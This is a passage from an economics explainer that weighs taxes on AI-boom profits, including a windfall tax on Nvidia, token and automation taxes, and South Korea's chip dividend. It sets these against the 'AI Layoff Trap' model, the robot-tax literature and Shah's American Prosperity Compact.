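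| Nvidia's profit falls by half | Under $1 billion | $160 billion | Under 1% |

The estimate is most sensitive to Nvidia's profit. Because the tax falls only on the increase in profit, a 1% fall in profit cuts tax revenue by about 2%, while a 1% change in the tax rate or the number of workers changes the result by only 1%. Lawmakers can set the rate and the baseline but not Nvidia's profit. The company forecasts sales of about $130 billion for its next quarter, so a fall doesn't look imminent. It has also raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer, so a drop in demand would be very expensive.

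The ordinary corporate tax already collects part of the gains from the AI boom. Nvidia's quarterly operating profit has risen by $41.5 billion in a year. At the normal 21% federal rate, the tax on that increase would be as much as $35 billion a year, roughly what the new tax would raise. The actual amount is probably lower, because American law taxes some export and foreign income at reduced rates.

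Extending the 25% tax to the increase in net profit at all four chipmakers would raise about $110 billion a year, or 69% of the cost. About 70% of that money would have to come from Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

### Profits in Asia and job losses in America

When an American company buys memory made in South Korea, South Korea normally has the right to tax the profit from making it. The United States can tax what foreign chipmakers earn at their American factories, but TSMC and Samsung still make most of their chips in Asia. A tariff on imported chips would raise money from these sales, but American importers would pay it, and American buyers could bear much of the cost. If the job losses come first in the United States, as Shah expects, it will need the money most urgently, but it can tax less than a third of the chipmakers' operating profit.

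Nvidia might also report less of its profit in the United States. Companies typically shift profit by placing the rights to a design in a subsidiary in a low-tax country and having their other subsidiaries pay it to use the design. Nvidia's profit comes largely from designs, so it is easier to move on paper than the profit of a memory factory. A 25% tax on top of the federal 21% would take 46 cents of each extra dollar of profit. Moving that dollar to a country that taxes it at 15% would save 31 cents, compared with 6 cents today.

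The global minimum tax only partly limits this. About 140 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinationals should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. If a country charges less, the parent company's government can collect the difference, and if that government doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. But in January 2026 the participating countries exempted groups with American parents from those cross-border charges, though each country can still top up the tax on profits within its own borders. Even where the minimum applies, a company can still avoid a 46% rate by paying 15% elsewhere.

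annode argues that a single defector, an Ireland or a Singapore, would be enough to bring down any coordinated tax, because capital would flow there. That goes too far, since the minimum tax lets other governments collect what a defector doesn't. But the American exemption shows how quickly a large country can get out of such a system. Congress could do a good deal alone by applying the tax to an American group's profits worldwide, which would remove most of the benefit of shifting them to a subsidiary. Moving the parent company abroad is also harder than annode suggests. American law generally goes on treating a company as American if the same shareholders own at least 80% of it after the move.

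annode's example of a business consisting of one founder and a swarm of AI agents is a better case of mobile capital. Such a company could start life in any country. It would also have to become extremely profitable before its absence made much difference to the budget. SK Hynix, which earns far more, can't move its factories to Singapore by filing papers.

### South Korea's debate over a chip dividend

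South Korea has openly debated sharing its AI windfall with its citizens. In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, President Lee Jae Myung's chief of staff for policy, called for a national dividend that would distribute excess tax revenue from the boom to everyone. Lee told The Economist that a form of basic income funded by some of the excess profits could be a useful option (Jung, 2026, *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*).

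Even without a windfall tax, the government expected corporate tax payments from Samsung and SK Hynix to reach about 125 trillion won ($82 billion) in 2027, at least 100 trillion won more than in 2025. That forecast dates from June, before both companies reported two more record quarters. The dispute has therefore been mainly about how to spend the extra tax revenue, although ministers and unions have also asked the companies to share profits directly with subcontractors' workers. Business groups objected to the government or unions having a say in how companies divide their profits. Other critics said that "excess" profit is hard to define, and that industries such as oil refining had also enjoyed windfalls in past booms. *Chipmakers face pressure to share ‘excess profits' despite investment pledge* (Nam, 2026) reports that the pressure continued after the Samsung and SK groups pledged to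 invest 4,755 trillion won in chips and AI infrastructure.

In July the government decided to save and invest much of the extra revenue. *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom* (Yi, 2026) describes a fund for industrial projects and for helping people in their twenties and thirties with housing and jobs. In late 2026 the leader of the ruling party, Kim Min-seok, revived the dividend as the "K-Bonus". Some analysts suggest using about 7.8 trillion won, a fifth of the fund's planned spending for 2027. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) reports that this would pay each person about 150,000 won, or $114. Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute says the government would first need parliament to pass a supplementary budget, because the rule that allows it to adjust a fifth of the spending covers only existing programs.

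The opposition calls the bonus a bid for votes and warns that it would add to inflation when the central bank has just raised interest rates for the third time in six months. Supporters cite figures that look a little like ghost GDP. Household income fell 2.1% after inflation in the third quarter, and retail sales fell 4.2% in October, while the chip companies had the best results in their history. Inflation alone turned a small rise in income into a fall, so these figures don't show that AI displaced anyone, but they do show that a country can collect an enormous AI windfall while its households get poorer. The proposed dividend would go to South Koreans, so an American who lost an office job would get nothing from it.

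### Who would bear the tax

A company that pays a tax may recover it by charging more. Who finally bears the cost, which economists call tax incidence, depends here on the kind of tax and on how scarce chips are.

Suppose a chipmaker spends 20 on each chip and can sell 100 − *p* chips at a price of *p*. Its most profitable price is 60, at which it sells 40 chips and makes a profit of 1,600. A 25% tax on profit takes 400. Raising the price to 65 would reduce the profit before tax to 1,575, so the company keeps the price at 60 and its shareholders bear the whole tax. A tax of 10 on each chip, however, raises the cost of each sale to 30. The most profitable price becomes 65, and buyers pay half the tax.

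Now suppose the factory can make only 30 chips. The company already charges 70, the highest price at which it can sell them all. If it raised the price to recover a tax of 10 a chip, some chips would go unsold, so shareholders bear even this tax in full. Memory makers are roughly in this position. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, and long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Nam 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). The company would have to absorb any new tax unless those agreements let it pass the tax on.

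Over a longer period, buyers could still end up paying for the tax. If a badly designed tax discourages new factories, chips stay scarce and expensive for longer, and cloud companies pass the higher cost on to their AI customers.

Model companies have much less room to absorb a tax. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively. A tax on profit would take little from them, so they would have little to pass on. A tax on the computing they use would raise their costs immediately, and companies that are losing money can't keep absorbing it for their customers.

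Even when shareholders bear the cost of a tax, they may live outside the country that collects it. Foreigners own part of Nvidia, for example. Americans also own part of the Asian chipmakers, so the United States can indirectly tax a small share of the profits made in South Korea. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to its shareholders for 2026, and the US government can tax whatever part of that reaches American residents as dividends or gains.

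### Winners missing from Shah's list

Invezz presents Shah's three groups as the main beneficiaries of the "AI trade". That makes them an investor's list of shares likely to rise, which leaves out most of the people who gain when AI replaces office workers.

Employers would be the first to gain from job cuts. Cutting 4 million jobs that pay $80,000 would save them $320 billion a year in wages. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion, and many of their customers pay for AI without having cut the staff whose work it helps with. The model companies would have to grow several times over to collect most of the $320 billion. In the Citrini note's example, half of the lost wages go to AI suppliers. On that split, $160 billion a year would go to employers or their customers, and a tax on chipmakers, data centers and model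 companies wouldn't cover it.

Some employees gain too. Samsung agreed to a bonus scheme that, Jung reports, could pay each worker in its memory division up to 600 million won (nearly $400,000) this year. Workers already pay income tax on bonuses, but a tax on company profit doesn't cover them because companies deduct them as a cost.

Consumers may eventually gain the most, once competition turns employers' savings into lower prices. The savings are then spread thinly across millions of customers and no company has an unusual profit left to tax, but the displaced workers still need the same support.

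## Would a tax on profits slow the layoffs?

A tax on AI gains could fund support for people who lose their jobs, or it could discourage employers from cutting jobs. A tax on profits is suited only to funding support. That may be all Shah wanted, but if the tax did nothing to slow layoffs, it would have to support the people laid off in every new round of the loop the Citrini note describes.

The most direct analysis of the problem is *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas of the University of Pennsylvania and Boston University. It appeared eight days after the Citrini note and cites it. The note describes a loop with no brake. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask why companies wouldn't slow the loop themselves, since they can all see that people without pay buy less.

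### Why competing firms automate too much

In their model, a number of identical firms sell to the same customers. People do all the work at first, and each firm then chooses what share of its tasks to hand to AI. Each automated task eliminates one job. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- *s* is the saving per automated task, equal to the wage *w* minus the cost of having AI do the task.
- *ℓ* is the customer spending lost per automated task, equal to *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*. Here *η* is income replacement, the share of lost pay that a new job or public support makes up, and *λ* is the share of income that workers spend on these firms' products.
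- *N* is the number of firms.
- *k* is the adjustment cost. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so when a firm has already automated a share *α* of its tasks, the next one costs an extra *kα* to integrate.

When a firm automates one more task, it saves *s* and pays *kα*. The market as a whole loses *ℓ* in spending, but the firms split sales equally, so only *ℓ*/*N* comes out of this firm's revenue. It keeps automating until *s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα* = 0, which gives

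*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms chose a common level to maximize their total profit, they would count the whole of the lost spending, and the best level for them would be

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

The difference is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, because each firm keeps all of the saving from a layoff while its rivals bear most of the lost sales. A monopolist has no rivals, so it chooses the joint optimum on its own. More competition makes the problem worse, contrary to what economists usually expect.

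Foreseeing the loss of sales wouldn't stop firms from automating, because a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do. If they hold back, the firm gains by automating. If they automate, their layoffs reduce its sales anyway, and by holding back it would lose the savings too. A voluntary agreement would fail because each member would do better by breaking it.

### The model with numbers

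Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3 per task, *λ* = 0.5, *η* = 0.3, seven firms and *k* = 1. They did not estimate these values from data.

Automating a task saves a firm 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. It also reduces spending by 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) × 1 = 0.35, but only a seventh of that loss, or 0.05, falls on the firm that automates. Each firm therefore automates 0.7 − 0.05 = 65% of its tasks, while the joint optimum is 0.7 − 0.35 = 35%.

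Owners and workers both lose when competition pushes automation from the joint optimum of 35% to 65%. Automation raises profit per original job by 0.061 of a wage at 35%, but by only 0.016 at 65%. Workers' total income, including income that replaces lost wages, falls to 75.5% of its original level at 35% and to 54.5% at 65%. If four of the seven firms managed to keep to an agreement, they would automate 50%, and the other three would still automate 65%.

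### Taxing profits and taxing automation

A 25% tax on profit doesn't change the firm's choice of 65%. A task that would have added 0.10 to profit now adds 0.075, so it is still worth automating, and a task that would have lost money still loses money. The firm maximizes (1 − *t*) times its profit, where *t* is the tax rate, and multiplying profit by a positive constant doesn't change which choice maximizes it. A windfall tax with a fixed baseline works the same way, because the baseline changes how much tax the firm pays but not which tasks are profitable.

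This result requires a tax that lets firms deduct all their costs. An ordinary corporate tax also falls on the normal return to investment, so it could slow automation a little as a side effect. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, recommend taxing economic rents because that doesn't discourage investment. But a tax that doesn't discourage investment in AI can't discourage the layoffs that the investment makes possible.

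An automation tax charges the firm for each task it hands to AI, which reduces the saving on that task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set the charge at *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), the part of the lost spending that falls on rivals. In the example, the charge is 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30 per task. The firm now automates 0.7 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 35% of its tasks, which is the joint optimum. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, and pollution taxes follow the same logic.

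A profits tax can still change the outcome through how the government spends the revenue. If paying it to displaced workers raises income replacement from 0.3 to 0.6, the spending lost per task falls to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the joint optimum rises to 50%. The harmful gap shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.17. But firms automate slightly more, about 67%, because each layoff reduces their sales by less.

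The extra support costs about 0.20 of a wage for each original job. Workers spend part of it with the taxed firms, whose profits before tax rise by about 0.09, so the owners get back nearly half of what they pay. They still wouldn't volunteer the money, because a firm that paid alone would get back only a small part of it.

The table also includes an automation tax whose revenue goes to the displaced workers. This support reduces the damage from each layoff, so the right tax is lower, at 0.21 per task.

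| Policy | Tasks automated | Joint optimum | Gap | Workers' income (100% before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new tax | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 54.5% |
| Profits tax, revenue spent on something else | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 54.5% |
| Profits tax, income replacement raised to 0.6 | 67% | 50% | 17 points | 73.1% |
| Automation tax of 0.30, returned to firms as a lump sum | 35% | 35% | 0 | 75.5% |
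| Automation tax of 0.21, paid to displaced workers | 45.5% | 45.5% | 0 | 77.7% |

The third row matters most for Shah's proposal. In this model, his tax would prevent no layoffs, but it would restore most of the income that workers would otherwise lose to over-automation. That is a considerable success if the aim is to soften workers' losses. It also means that the cost of support would keep rising as AI improves. Shah's fuller plan, published after the interview, includes a separate tax on displacement.

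The result depends on the money reaching the people who lost their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a basic income as the same payment to everyone, which raises spending by a fixed amount. A layoff then removes as much spending as before, and the firms stay at 65%. They warn against applying this finding to every basic-income scheme. Scott, a basic-income campaigner who accepts the paper's core idea, thinks they get this part wrong.

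I think the paper also slightly overstates how completely the profits tax cancels out. It treats the revenue as a fixed sum, although revenue rises and falls with profits. A tax that pays workers a quarter of all profit is much like giving them a quarter of the shares. The paper's own formula for shared ownership then gives 64.4% instead of 65%, a difference too small to matter for policy.

### Taxing the companies that sell AI

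The firms in the model use AI to replace their own employees, while Shah's three groups of winners sell AI or supply what it runs on. Taxing them can affect layoffs at other companies only by changing what employers pay for AI.

A tax on the suppliers' profits wouldn't raise their prices, at least at first, so AI would still cost 0.3 per task and employers would still automate 65% of tasks. Shah's tax is therefore even less directly connected to the layoffs than the tax in the model.

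A tax on computing or on AI usage works differently because suppliers can pass it on. If a charge of 0.30 per task reached employers in full, it would double the price of AI to 0.60 and reduce automation to 35%, as the automation tax would. If only half the charge reached them, automation would fall to 50%. While chips remain scarce, suppliers would absorb the tax, and automation would stay near 65%.

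The rate would also have to be very high. In the example, the right tax equals 100% of the price of AI. The Citrini note's product manager earns $15,000 a month. The matching tax would be 30% of that, or $4,500 a month, which is more than 22 times the AI agent's $200 price. A 10% usage tax would add $20, and hardly any employer would keep a product manager to avoid that. Where AI is this cheap, an ordinary usage tax would raise money but save few jobs. It would matter more for tasks that AI can do only slightly more cheaply than people.

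Several proposals in 2026 would tax tokens, the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure usage. Congressman Greg Casar wants to tax AI providers on tokens and the computing behind them, at a higher rate when the customer is a big corporation. He points out that this tax works even if employers fire people before AI companies make a profit. That is an advantage over Shah's version while OpenAI and Anthropic are still losing money. An interview about the plan on TaxProf Blog describes a tax on the higher of two measures, one of them revenue from AI sales, so that companies can't avoid it by redefining a token.

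A conference paper, *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, argues that a token tax would apply where people use AI, wherever the models run. This would suit the United States, which could tax AI use at home but can't tax most of the chipmakers' profits in Asia. According to the paper, nobody has yet modeled how much of a token tax suppliers would pass on to customers, or how much useful activity it would prevent.

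Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues for taxing the AI tokens that firms use in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026). He sees a bias in the existing system because American employers pay Social Security contributions for every worker but nothing for AI. Together with Medicare contributions, these come to 7.65% of most wages. In the worked example, adding 7.65% to the cost of a worker would raise automation by almost eight points, to about 73%. Rajan's tax would start at a low rate and rise with experience, but he gives no number. It would also cover foreign AI providers, although payments to them would be harder for the government to track.

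He would also give employers a tax credit for retraining. They could use a third of it each year the worker stays employed, even at another company, so the credit would reward only training that leads to lasting work. A government could restrict the credit to companies that owe the token tax, so that those using the most AI would have the strongest reason to retrain people.

Rajan's point about payroll taxes suggests one way Shah's tax could slow layoffs. If a government used the revenue to cut employers' payroll taxes, people would cost less to employ and automation would save companies less. But the illustrative windfall tax on Nvidia would fund only a small cut. It would raise $33 billion a year, well under 1% of federal revenue, while payroll taxes supply about 36%, according to Korinek and Lockwood. Money spent on the cut would also be unavailable to help people already out of work.

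### How well the model fits the economy

The layoff model leaves out a great deal, and some of its simplifications exaggerate the problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore seem too confident when they argue that most of what it leaves out would make the problem worse.

Layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think modeling a single sector understates the harm. But their example assumes that workers spend half their income on the products of the sector that employs them, and insurance clerks, for instance, don't spend half their income on insurance. The assumption makes sense only if the "sector" is most of the consumer economy, which has far more than the example's seven firms. With that many firms, each one ignores the lost spending almost completely and automates 70%, so the main result still holds. An agreement or a tax, however, would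 have to cover nearly every employer in the country.

The model covers a single period, so nobody in it retrains or starts a new kind of business. Over time, income replacement would probably rise as displaced workers found jobs, which would lower the right automation tax. If everyone soon earned as much as before, *η* would be 1, no spending would be lost, and 70% automation would be both the firms' choice and the best outcome. If people moved to better-paid work, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect *η* to stay below 1 because studies of past layoffs have found large and lasting losses of earnings.

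Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume identical firms, but in real industries some firms adopt AI sooner than others. Rajan cites a Census Bureau survey from May 2026 in which 37% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI in any way, compared with 20% of those with fewer than 20. A company that automates early can cut its prices and take customers from slower rivals, which gives every firm another reason to automate quickly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find the same effect when they let AI produce more than a person does. Each firm automates more to win market share, but none gains any because the firms are identical. The best tax is then higher than 0.30.

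The basic version assumes that owners buy none of the firms' products. If owners spent 40% of their profits on them, the firms would automate about 62% instead of 65%, and the joint optimum would stay at 35%. The assumption makes little difference in this example, but it matters more in markets where owners are big customers.

The model assumes fixed wages, but job losses would probably push down pay, which makes people cheaper relative to AI. If wages fell by 20%, the firms would automate 46% and the joint optimum would be 22%. Fewer people would lose their jobs, but the rest would earn less, so workers would be unlikely to see this as a solution.

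A less obvious problem is that output never falls in the basic model. The firms make as many goods after the layoffs as before, and prices drop until customers can afford them all. At 65% automation, the price of each unit falls by 0.23 of a wage. Anyone who still has an income can buy more with it, but adding up money profits and money wages leaves out that gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this when they discuss more productive AI, but the same objection weakens their claim that over-automation leaves both workers and owners worse off.

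The data so far show no sign of the trap. What would distinguish it is profits falling during mass layoffs, because cheaper production normally raises profits. American corporate profits rose strongly in the second and third quarters of 2026, and the number of white-collar jobs barely changed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say profits would fall this way only with much more displacement than has happened yet, and they describe their paper as identifying a weakness rather than an active crisis. The paper is therefore a good guide to which taxes could slow layoffs, but it is weak evidence that layoffs need slowing now.

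### What economists recommend for robots

Older studies of whether and how much governments should tax robots mostly recommend a small tax that ends after a few decades. They start from a well-known result in public finance that governments shouldn't tax the machines and materials businesses use in production, but should let the economy produce as much as possible and then redistribute the income.

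*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) explains why that rule can fail. In its model, robots can do routine jobs and make workers in other jobs more productive. The government wants to help routine workers, but it sees only people's incomes and can't tell who could have earned more. If it is generous to everyone with a low income, some highly skilled people will work less to qualify. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between the two groups before any income tax applies, so the government can be more generous without giving skilled people as much reason to work less.

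In the 2020 version of the paper, the best tax on robots is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after that, and zero from then on. The tax is meant to help people who chose routine work long ago and can't change occupation. Once they have retired, it would only give young people less reason to learn something else. This is awkward for Shah's five-year horizon, because today's office workers mostly chose their occupations before anyone knew that AI could do the work, so by the model's logic the case for a tax would be strongest at the start.

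Rebelo and colleagues also reject the popular argument, which they attribute to Bill Gates, that a tax on robots should replace the taxes workers once paid. In their model, automation raises output and total tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace. Shah argued that revenue would shrink because governments tax wages more heavily than profits. Who is right depends on how much the economy grows and how much of that growth is taxed. In the model, a government would also always be tempted to extend the tax past its planned end, as Britain did three times with its levy on oil and gas.

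Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reach a similar answer with fewer assumptions about how production works. Their method relies mainly on how robots change wages at different points of the income distribution, and they use evidence from American industry between 1990 and 2007. Their draft put the best tax at 3.78% to 6.42%. The published version lowered this to between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, as Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reported for MIT. Werning said people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The best rate might fall as robots spread, because each additional robot may have less effect on wages. Industrial robots mostly affected factory workers, though, so these percentages don't apply directly to AI in offices.

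Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2024) comes closest to the situation Shah describes. In its model, displaced workers take time to find new jobs and can't borrow enough to get through the bad years. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. The best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. It increases the time needed to complete half of the automation from 16 years to 22. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%.

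| Work | Recommended tax | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6% in successive decades, then zero | Older workers can't change occupation |
| Costinot and Werning | 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value in the published version | Income tax can't distinguish between types of worker |
| Beraja and Zorzi | About 5%, rising to 7%, near zero by year 25 | Displaced workers find jobs slowly and can't borrow enough |
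| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | 0.30 of a wage per task, or 100% of the AI's cost, in the example | Many competing firms, and lost pay that nobody fully replaces |
| Chicago Booth Review | A token tax, low at first, with no stated rate | The tax system favors AI over workers |

One rate is so much higher than the rest because the studies address different problems, not because the last two rows concern AI and the others robots or automation in general. Robot-tax studies assume that people and firms spend enough to buy everything the economy can produce, and focus on who gets the income, while Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas focus on lost customers. The studies also differ in how strongly firms react to a tax. A 7% tax would reduce automation only from 65% to about 63% in the layoff model, whereas a similar rate delays it by years in Beraja and Zorzi's. To choose between these rates, economists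 would need to know how sensitive real employers are to the price of AI, and no one has good estimates yet.

Beraja and Zorzi also provide the best argument for Shah's approach. If the government could give displaced workers enough money at the right time, they wouldn't run short, and their hardship would no longer be a reason to slow automation. The average worker in an automated occupation would need about $20,000 to match the benefits of the tax. For the 4 million people in Shah's scenario, that would be $80 billion, about two and a half years of revenue from the illustrative tax on Nvidia. But the government would also have to pay people who keep their jobs at lower pay, and there could be many times more of them. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that slowing automation may be cheaper for the government than compensating everyone it hurts.

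### The cost in lost productivity

An automation tax makes employers keep people in jobs that AI could do more cheaply. In the worked example, it stops firms from automating the tasks between 35% and 65%, which would have saved them 6% of the original wage bill after the adjustment cost. Whether the country loses nearly that much depends on what the displaced workers would have done next. If they would have moved to other useful work, the tax prevents that work from being done, but if they would have been unemployed, society loses much less by keeping them in their old jobs.

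Opponents of these taxes expect most people to find other work. Advisor Perspectives' *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) accepts that AI may eliminate many jobs but argues against slowing it, because higher living standards depend on higher productivity. Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on computing to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. They would instead tax the AI services that consumers buy and exempt AI that businesses use in production. That is a sensible way to raise money, but it would do almost nothing to slow layoffs because it exempts the uses that replace office workers. The article discloses that Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic.

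Their view has some formal support. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) uses a model fitted to the American economy and finds that the best robot tax is zero in its main case. But the model describes the economy after it has settled down, and most supporters of a robot tax would agree that it should be zero by then. The dispute is about the years before that. Rajan, who favors a token tax, also expects AI to create some jobs, since companies that can produce more cheaply can lower their prices and sell more. He wants a low starting rate to avoid holding this back.

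The best reason to accept some loss of productivity from a tax is that AI could eliminate jobs quickly. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) note in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that when demand for a skill declines gradually, some workers retire and new ones train for something else, so fewer people lose their jobs. In one of their scenarios, AI reduces the number of workers by 2% over three decades, while Shah's scenario would eliminate 2.5% of American jobs in 18 months. A tax that spread Shah's job losses over ten years could prevent a lot of hardship, but if the transition were already slow, the tax would mostly make the country poorer.

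An automation tax would also be hard to run. A tax based on layoffs would miss start-ups that use AI from the beginning and never hire anyone, while one based on tokens would also fall on a doctor who uses AI to check a diagnosis and displaces nobody. If one country acted alone, companies might automate abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a charge at the border.

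To avoid an unnecessary sacrifice, the plan described on TaxProf Blog would start with a low rate and raise it if AI causes significant job losses. But official statistics don't record which job losses AI caused, and employers rarely undo a reorganization once they have paid for it. By the time the figures justified a high rate, many of the layoffs it could have prevented would already have happened.

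## The fuller plan Shah published after the interview

On 23 February the hosts of TBPN asked Shah what he would have done differently if he had known how many people would read the Citrini note. He said that he would have finished his essay on solutions, and that he hoped to publish it by the end of that week. On 11 March, ARK's notes for The Brainstorm still described it as due "in the coming weeks". It appeared later as the American Prosperity Compact, the third part of a series that Hidden Forces calls "The Global Intelligence Crisis".

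The most detailed account of the plan comes from a critic, annode, who quotes Shah's essay but gives no tax rates, thresholds or payment amounts, though Shah may well have set some. The description below is based on that critique and Shah's interviews, and the rates in the examples are made up.

### The four parts

Shah named the parts the Foundation, the Circuit Breaker, the Backstop and the Accelerator. annode lists the contents of only the Accelerator, which is about deregulation and energy. The other names suggest permanent taxes, automatic triggers and support for people who lose their jobs, in that order, but this is a guess. The plan as a whole contains these measures:

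- a corporate "value-added" tax
- a displacement tax, which rises as a company replaces workers with AI
- automatic triggers, which change taxes or spending when some economic measure crosses a threshold
- payments to displaced workers
- an American AI Dividend Fund, modeled on Alaska's oil fund, which would send every citizen a check
- looser occupational licensing, looser rules on which medical staff may do which tasks, and more energy supply

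According to an unofficial summary of the debate on The Brainstorm, Shah had already suggested separating health insurance and other benefits from employment, teaching the whole population to use AI, and correcting a tax system that taxes labor more than AI. Separating insurance from jobs would help people like the note's product manager, who lost her health coverage along with her salary. annode doesn't mention that proposal, so it may not be in the Compact.

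### The value-added tax

A value-added tax normally falls on a company's sales minus its purchases from other companies. The company can't subtract wages, so the tax covers wages and profit together.

Suppose a firm has sales of 100, buys 30 of supplies, pays 50 in wages and keeps 20 as profit. Its value added is 70. It then replaces 30 of wages with AI services that cost 10. Wages fall to 20, profit doubles to 40, and value added falls to 60 because the firm now buys more from outside. The table shows each tax calculated separately.

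| Tax | Before | After the firm automates |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on wages | 15 | 6 |
| 21% on profit | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10% on value added | 7 | 6, plus 1 from the AI supplier |

The first two taxes together raise 19.2 before and 14.4 after. Taxes on the AI supplier's own wages and profit would add at most 3, so the government still loses money. The value-added tax raises 7 both times. This difference matters a good deal in the United States, where taxes on labor raise about three quarters of federal revenue and consumption taxes play only a minor role, according to Brookings' *Future tax policy*.

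A broad tax also needs only a low rate. Consumer spending is roughly 70% of GDP, or about $22 trillion a year. A value-added tax of about 1.5% on half of that spending would raise $160 billion, enough to replace half the pay of 4 million displaced workers. The illustrative 25% tax on Nvidia's extra profit would cover a fifth of the $160 billion.

But companies usually add a value-added tax to their prices, so the displaced workers would pay some of it. The tax wouldn't slow layoffs either, since the firm that automated in the example pays 6 instead of 7 while its profit doubles. If the AI came from a foreign supplier that paid no tax, the firm could still subtract the 10 it spent, so the government would in effect give it a 10% discount for replacing its staff. Most countries avoid this by charging the tax on imports.

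Shah may not mean a standard value-added tax. He wants global tax coordination so that companies can't "trivially reroute profits", but a standard value-added tax has much less of that problem because it depends on where the customers are. He also defends a "moderately higher rate", which sounds more like an increase in the existing corporate tax. A standard value-added tax would tax wages as well as profit, while a higher corporate rate would again face the objections that it deters investment and drives capital abroad.

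### The displacement tax

Unlike a tax on profits, the displacement tax could slow layoffs, because it makes replacing each worker more expensive. But to collect it, officials need a way to measure how far a company has replaced people.

One possible measure of displacement is the share of value added that goes to wages. In the example, it falls 38 points, from 71% to 33%. If the tax took 1% of value added for every ten-point fall, the firm would owe about 2.3. Automation raised its profit by 20, so it would still automate and pay the tax. The tax would have to take a third of the firm's value added to stop it from automating. A mild displacement tax would therefore mostly raise money, while a steep one would raise little because firms would keep their staff to avoid it.

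The measure would also catch some companies that displaced nobody. If a firm outsources its payroll department, its wages fall even though the same people may be doing the same work. A drug company's wage share drops when a new medicine sells well.

Lawmakers would also have to choose whether to base the tax on a company's current wage share or on the change in that share. If the tax depends on the change, a start-up that has always run on AI owes nothing and can take customers from an older rival that pays the tax. The rival's staff then lose their jobs anyway. If the tax depends on the current share, the start-up pays the top rate from its first day, although it never laid anyone off.

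This part of the plan is hard to reconcile with what Shah had said before. According to the summary of The Brainstorm, he and the ARK panel agreed that regulation should not slow the deployment of AI. A displacement tax high enough to protect jobs would slow it.

### The automatic triggers

In the Citrini note's scenario, the government reacts too late. Automatic triggers are a sensible answer because Congress could agree on them before a crisis, and payments could then begin without another vote.

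The difficulty is choosing what to measure. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a well-known rule that would start automatic payments when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. With unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, the rule would not have started payments. It could also miss much of the damage Shah expects, such as people giving up looking for work or a former product manager driving for Uber.

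Hidden Forces reports that Shah thinks new taxes and a dividend will become politically necessary as labor's share of national income declines, so labor's share is another obvious candidate for the trigger. But a trigger set at 53% would have been met in the second quarter of 2026, when consumer spending was growing strongly and there was no slump to relieve.

A combined trigger, such as a fall in labor's share together with a fall in white-collar employment, might work better. It would give fewer false alarms but start later. Triggers also need a rule for switching off. Ordinary unemployment support assumes that people will return to work at similar pay, but according to the note, many never will.

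### The dividend fund and the Accelerator

Alaska puts at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into its Permanent Fund, invests the money, and pays residents a yearly dividend from the earnings. longform.social puts the average dividend at less than $2,000 per person and falling. About 340 million people live in the United States, so paying each of them $2,000 would cost $680 billion a year.

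A fund that saves first would take a long time to pay large dividends. The illustrative tax on Nvidia would raise $33 billion a year, or just under $100 per American if the government paid it all out at once. If the fund invested that money and paid out 4% a year, the first dividend would be about $4 per person. After ten years of deposits, it would be about $40. Shah worries about losses within 18 months to five years, so for most of that time nearly all the support would have to come from the payments to displaced workers.

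The Accelerator is meant to make it easier for people to earn a living in other ways. Many American states require a license for jobs such as cutting hair or selling real estate, and a license from one state may not be valid in another. Looser rules would let a laid-off office worker start one of these jobs sooner. Changing medical rules would let nurses and pharmacists do some work now reserved for doctors, in one of the few fields where employment is still growing.

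Both changes could help individuals, but by Shah's reasoning they would also send more people into those jobs and hold down pay there. More energy supply would create construction work and lower bills, but it would also remove one of the main limits on new data centers, and so might speed up the displacement the rest of the plan is meant to cushion.

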